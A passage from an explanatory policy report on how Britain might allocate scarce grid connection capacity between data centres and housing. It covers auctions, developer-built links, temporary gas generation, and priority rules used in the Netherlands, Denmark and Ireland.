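If a 100 MW data centre running at full power could repeat the Phoenix result reliably, it would free 25 MW for three hours. That would cover a typical evening peak and leave capacity for about 3,600 homes. It would not be enough after a fault that took weeks to repair, or during several cold days with little wind. Based on the London figures, the same data centre could offer only 10 MW for ten hours. For longer shortages, it would need to use batteries, run its own generators or cut its computing further.

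### Auctions

DESNZ also asked whether auctions should help allocate capacity. It suggested using them to sell capacity that a departing project had released in a crowded area or that the government had reserved in advance.

Suppose 60 MW becomes available at a substation and NESO invites sealed bids. Winners pay what they bid, and bidders will accept part of the capacity they request. The bids in this example are invented.

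| Bidder | Capacity wanted | Bid per MW | Open auction | With 10 MW set aside for homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre A | 40 MW | £600,000 | 40 MW | 40 MW |
| Data centre B | 20 MW | £400,000 | 20 MW | 10 MW |
| Factory | 15 MW | £200,000 | None | None |
| Housebuilders | 10 MW | £150,000 | None | 10 MW |
| Paid by the data centres | – | – | £32m | £28m |

The case for an auction is that developers know better than officials how much an early connection is worth to them. The capacity would go to whoever values it most, and the public would receive money that a speculator might otherwise make by selling a site with a connection. Unlike Ofgem's proposed commitment fee, the payment would not be refunded when the project connected.

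Energy UK replies that the "natural winner of every auction" would probably be a data centre developer. It suggests holding separate auctions, or setting aside capacity for housing and other uses based on regional forecasts. In the example, setting aside 10 MW for about 1,400 homes would mean losing £4 million in bids from data centres, or about £2,800 per home. Ministers could then decide openly whether the homes were worth that much.

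Housebuilders might sometimes win, however, because each home needs so little capacity. They could match data centre B by paying £2,800 per home. Ofgem's model of a 100 MW data centre gives a rough idea of how high the bidding might go. Without a fee, that project is worth £83 million more if it connects in 2029 instead of 2035, so its developer might pay up to £830,000 per MW for the earlier date. Matching that would cost a housebuilder about £5,800 per home. The developer of an expensive private estate might be able to afford this, but a housing association with a fixed budget could find it much harder.

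More seriously, many users who need the capacity would never bid. A hospital can't raise its income by connecting early, and a small builder may not know what it needs until it has planning permission. Energy UK warns that users who lack the staff or information to take part could face shortages later. It also asks where the money would go, for example whether it would reduce energy bills.

A rich company could also buy capacity to keep it from a rival, so auction winners would need strict deadlines for using it. Auctions would probably work best inside an AI Growth Zone, where data centres would compete for capacity that the government had already reserved. Homes would lose no further capacity, and officials would not have to choose which company gets it.

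### Letting developers build their own links

In the June *Connect Update*, Ofgem set out plans to let more developers build high-voltage equipment instead of waiting for a transmission owner to do it. The plans have two versions, and both apply only to the transmission network.

Under the first option, the developer builds the equipment and hands it over. The option now has a two-kilometre limit and applies only to equipment that nobody else is likely to share. Ofgem decided to widen it using the Planning and Infrastructure Act, and expects this to replace several industry proposals that were going through the slower code process.

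Developers in Ireland have had this option for more than 20 years, and most choose it. Ofgem cites Irish case studies in which projects cost about 20% less and finished 11 months sooner. These are selected examples, so they don't show the average benefit.

Under the second version, the developer or a specialist company keeps the equipment. An owner currently needs either a transmission licence written for large networks or an individual exemption from the Secretary of State. Ofgem is prioritising a simpler "independent transmission owner" licence, based partly on the licence for small distribution networks. It considered publishing its interpretation of the existing law instead, but concluded this would not give investors enough certainty. The government is also considering a general exemption for some kinds of project.

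Large sites would also need connections at a higher voltage, since they would have their own substations to step it down. Customers in Scotland can already get offers of these connections. Ofgem was working with NESO and National Grid to make them available in England and Wales.

The main limitation is that a developer can build its own line to the grid but can't add capacity on the main network. A data centre that finishes its line 11 months early gains nothing if the main network will be full until 2037. Ofgem acknowledged that work on the existing network might still have to come first.

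Homes could benefit indirectly if transmission owners had more engineers free to work on shared lines and substations, but they could lose out if data centres used scarce transformers and contractors for private links. Ofgem aims to ensure that other consumers do not pay more because a developer chose to build its own connection. It planned to consult in the autumn on draft rule changes for the first version and on an initial proposal for the new licence, followed by a further consultation on the detailed licence conditions.

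Ofgem also listed wider efforts to expand the grid, including a new incentive for transmission owners to connect customers faster and competitions to choose who builds some new lines. Building more capacity is the only remedy that would eventually let everyone connect, but it is the slowest.

### Gas while they wait

Some data centres plan to generate their own electricity until the grid can supply them. PoliticsHome reports that ministers and technology companies discussed temporary on-site generation, including fuel cells running on natural gas, at the government's AI Energy Council in June 2025, well before the March consultation.

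In October's Data Centre Covenant, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, the government promised a "tightly controlled framework" for temporary generation. Only "exceptionally strategic" projects will be able to use it, and only if reserving, reallocating or transferring grid capacity can't provide power in time. Projects will also have to meet conditions on matters such as energy security. A spokesperson told Alexander that the government expects data centres to use clean power, with exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances".

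Developers' plans appear to go further than that. In June Ofgem counted about 117 active cases of customers seeking gas connections, ranging from enquiries to formal applications, and understood data centres to be the main reason for the increase. Alexander cites a BBC report that several large projects, including sites near Slough and Cardiff, were considering gas turbines. The quoted passages of the Covenant do not make clear whether a developer without "exceptionally strategic" status could still go ahead with ordinary planning and environmental permission.

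Gas is attractive because connections are quick. In *Pipe dream*, Anthony at GridteamAI (2026) cites the gas networks' trade body, which says a new gas connection typically takes six months to two years. It said in April that seven data centre applications had secured connections for a total of 15.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) of gas, apparently per year. Anthony estimates that this could produce 6 to 8 TWh of electricity, enough to run about 0.7 to 0.9 GW of data centres around the clock.

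That would be a lot of gas for a country trying to stop relying on it. In one of NESO's two pathways to clean power, gas plants without carbon capture generate 18.1 TWh across Great Britain in 2030. The seven data centres would generate between a third and just over two-fifths as much. However, the estimate assumes they burn all the gas for electricity, and some of the centres may want gas only for backup or may never open.

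Official figures might miss some of this gas. Anthony points out that the government's measure of clean power includes ordinary on-site generators but leaves out most gas plants that produce both heat and power. A data centre that used the heat from its engines could therefore fall outside the measure. Energy UK wants compulsory carbon reporting to make sure gas remains a temporary solution.

If a data centre used gas temporarily instead of taking the next available grid capacity, that capacity might be free for homes for a few years. But the data centre would presumably keep its place in the queue, so the network company would still have to plan for its arrival. The company could offer the capacity to homes only if it was sure of having more by the time the data centre connected.

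### Ranking users by need

The Netherlands gives priority to broad categories of need instead of a list of projects. In April 2024 the Dutch regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), adopted a priority order for areas where the grid is full:

1. projects that relieve congestion, such as suitably operated batteries;
2. security, including defence, the police and emergency health care;
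3. basic needs, including housing, schools and drinking water.

Other applicants, including ordinary commercial data centres, come afterwards. ACM may have changed the details since 2024, but this order puts housing well ahead of data centres. By contrast, the March proposals named AI Growth Zones and included no commitment on housing.

In the earlier example of a substation with 60 MW to spare, the 1,400 homes would connect in 2029, once the speculative developer had left, under either the Dutch order or Ofgem's fee without a priority list. But the Dutch order would protect the homes even if they had applied after the viable data centre.

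A ranking by category is also more predictable, since a builder can see in advance where a project stands without needing a minister's sponsorship. But it handles exceptional projects less well. For example, a steelworks that would close without a new connection could rank behind a small housing scheme that could easily wait. A ranking also doesn't add any capacity, and thousands of Dutch businesses were still waiting in 2025.

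Denmark has gone further in the same direction and, Alexander reports, is moving data centres to the back of the connection queue. This would protect homes from competition with new data centres, but a blanket rule could delay data centres that are flexible, well located or needed for public services.

Ireland concentrates on what data centres must contribute. They used 23% of the country's electricity in 2025, according to Alexander, up from about 15% four years earlier. New data centre connections in the Dublin area were temporarily halted after long queues formed. Energy UK notes that the Irish system operator can now consider location when deciding whether to accept each application.

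The Irish regulator's policy of December 2025 again allows new data centres to connect to the grid, but on strict conditions. They must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the power they request and that the wider electricity system can use. They must also get most of their electricity from additional renewable projects in Ireland. Similar conditions in Britain could help with national power shortages on cold evenings. They would help homes served by a crowded substation only if the new generators or batteries were close enough to relieve it.

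Grid restrictions can also increase the use of gas, as in Ireland, where some operators responded by building sites that run entirely off the grid. Digitalisation World's *Data centres and the challenge of access to affordable and sustainable power* describes one outside Dublin, switched on in March 2026, that runs on gas turbines and batteries. Paul Murphy, an Irish opposition politician, told Alexander that the regulator was now proposing cheaper gas contracts for data centres that agreed to interruptions. He expected them to burn diesel when the gas stopped, which would be worse for the climate.

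The same could happen in Britain if NESO cut the electricity supply to data centres whose only backup was diesel. Rules on flexible connections would therefore need to cover what a data centre does during a cut, as well as how much power it gives up. It is too early to know whether the terms of the Irish policy will lead to cleaner backup or push more data centres off the grid, because few sites approved under it could have opened yet.
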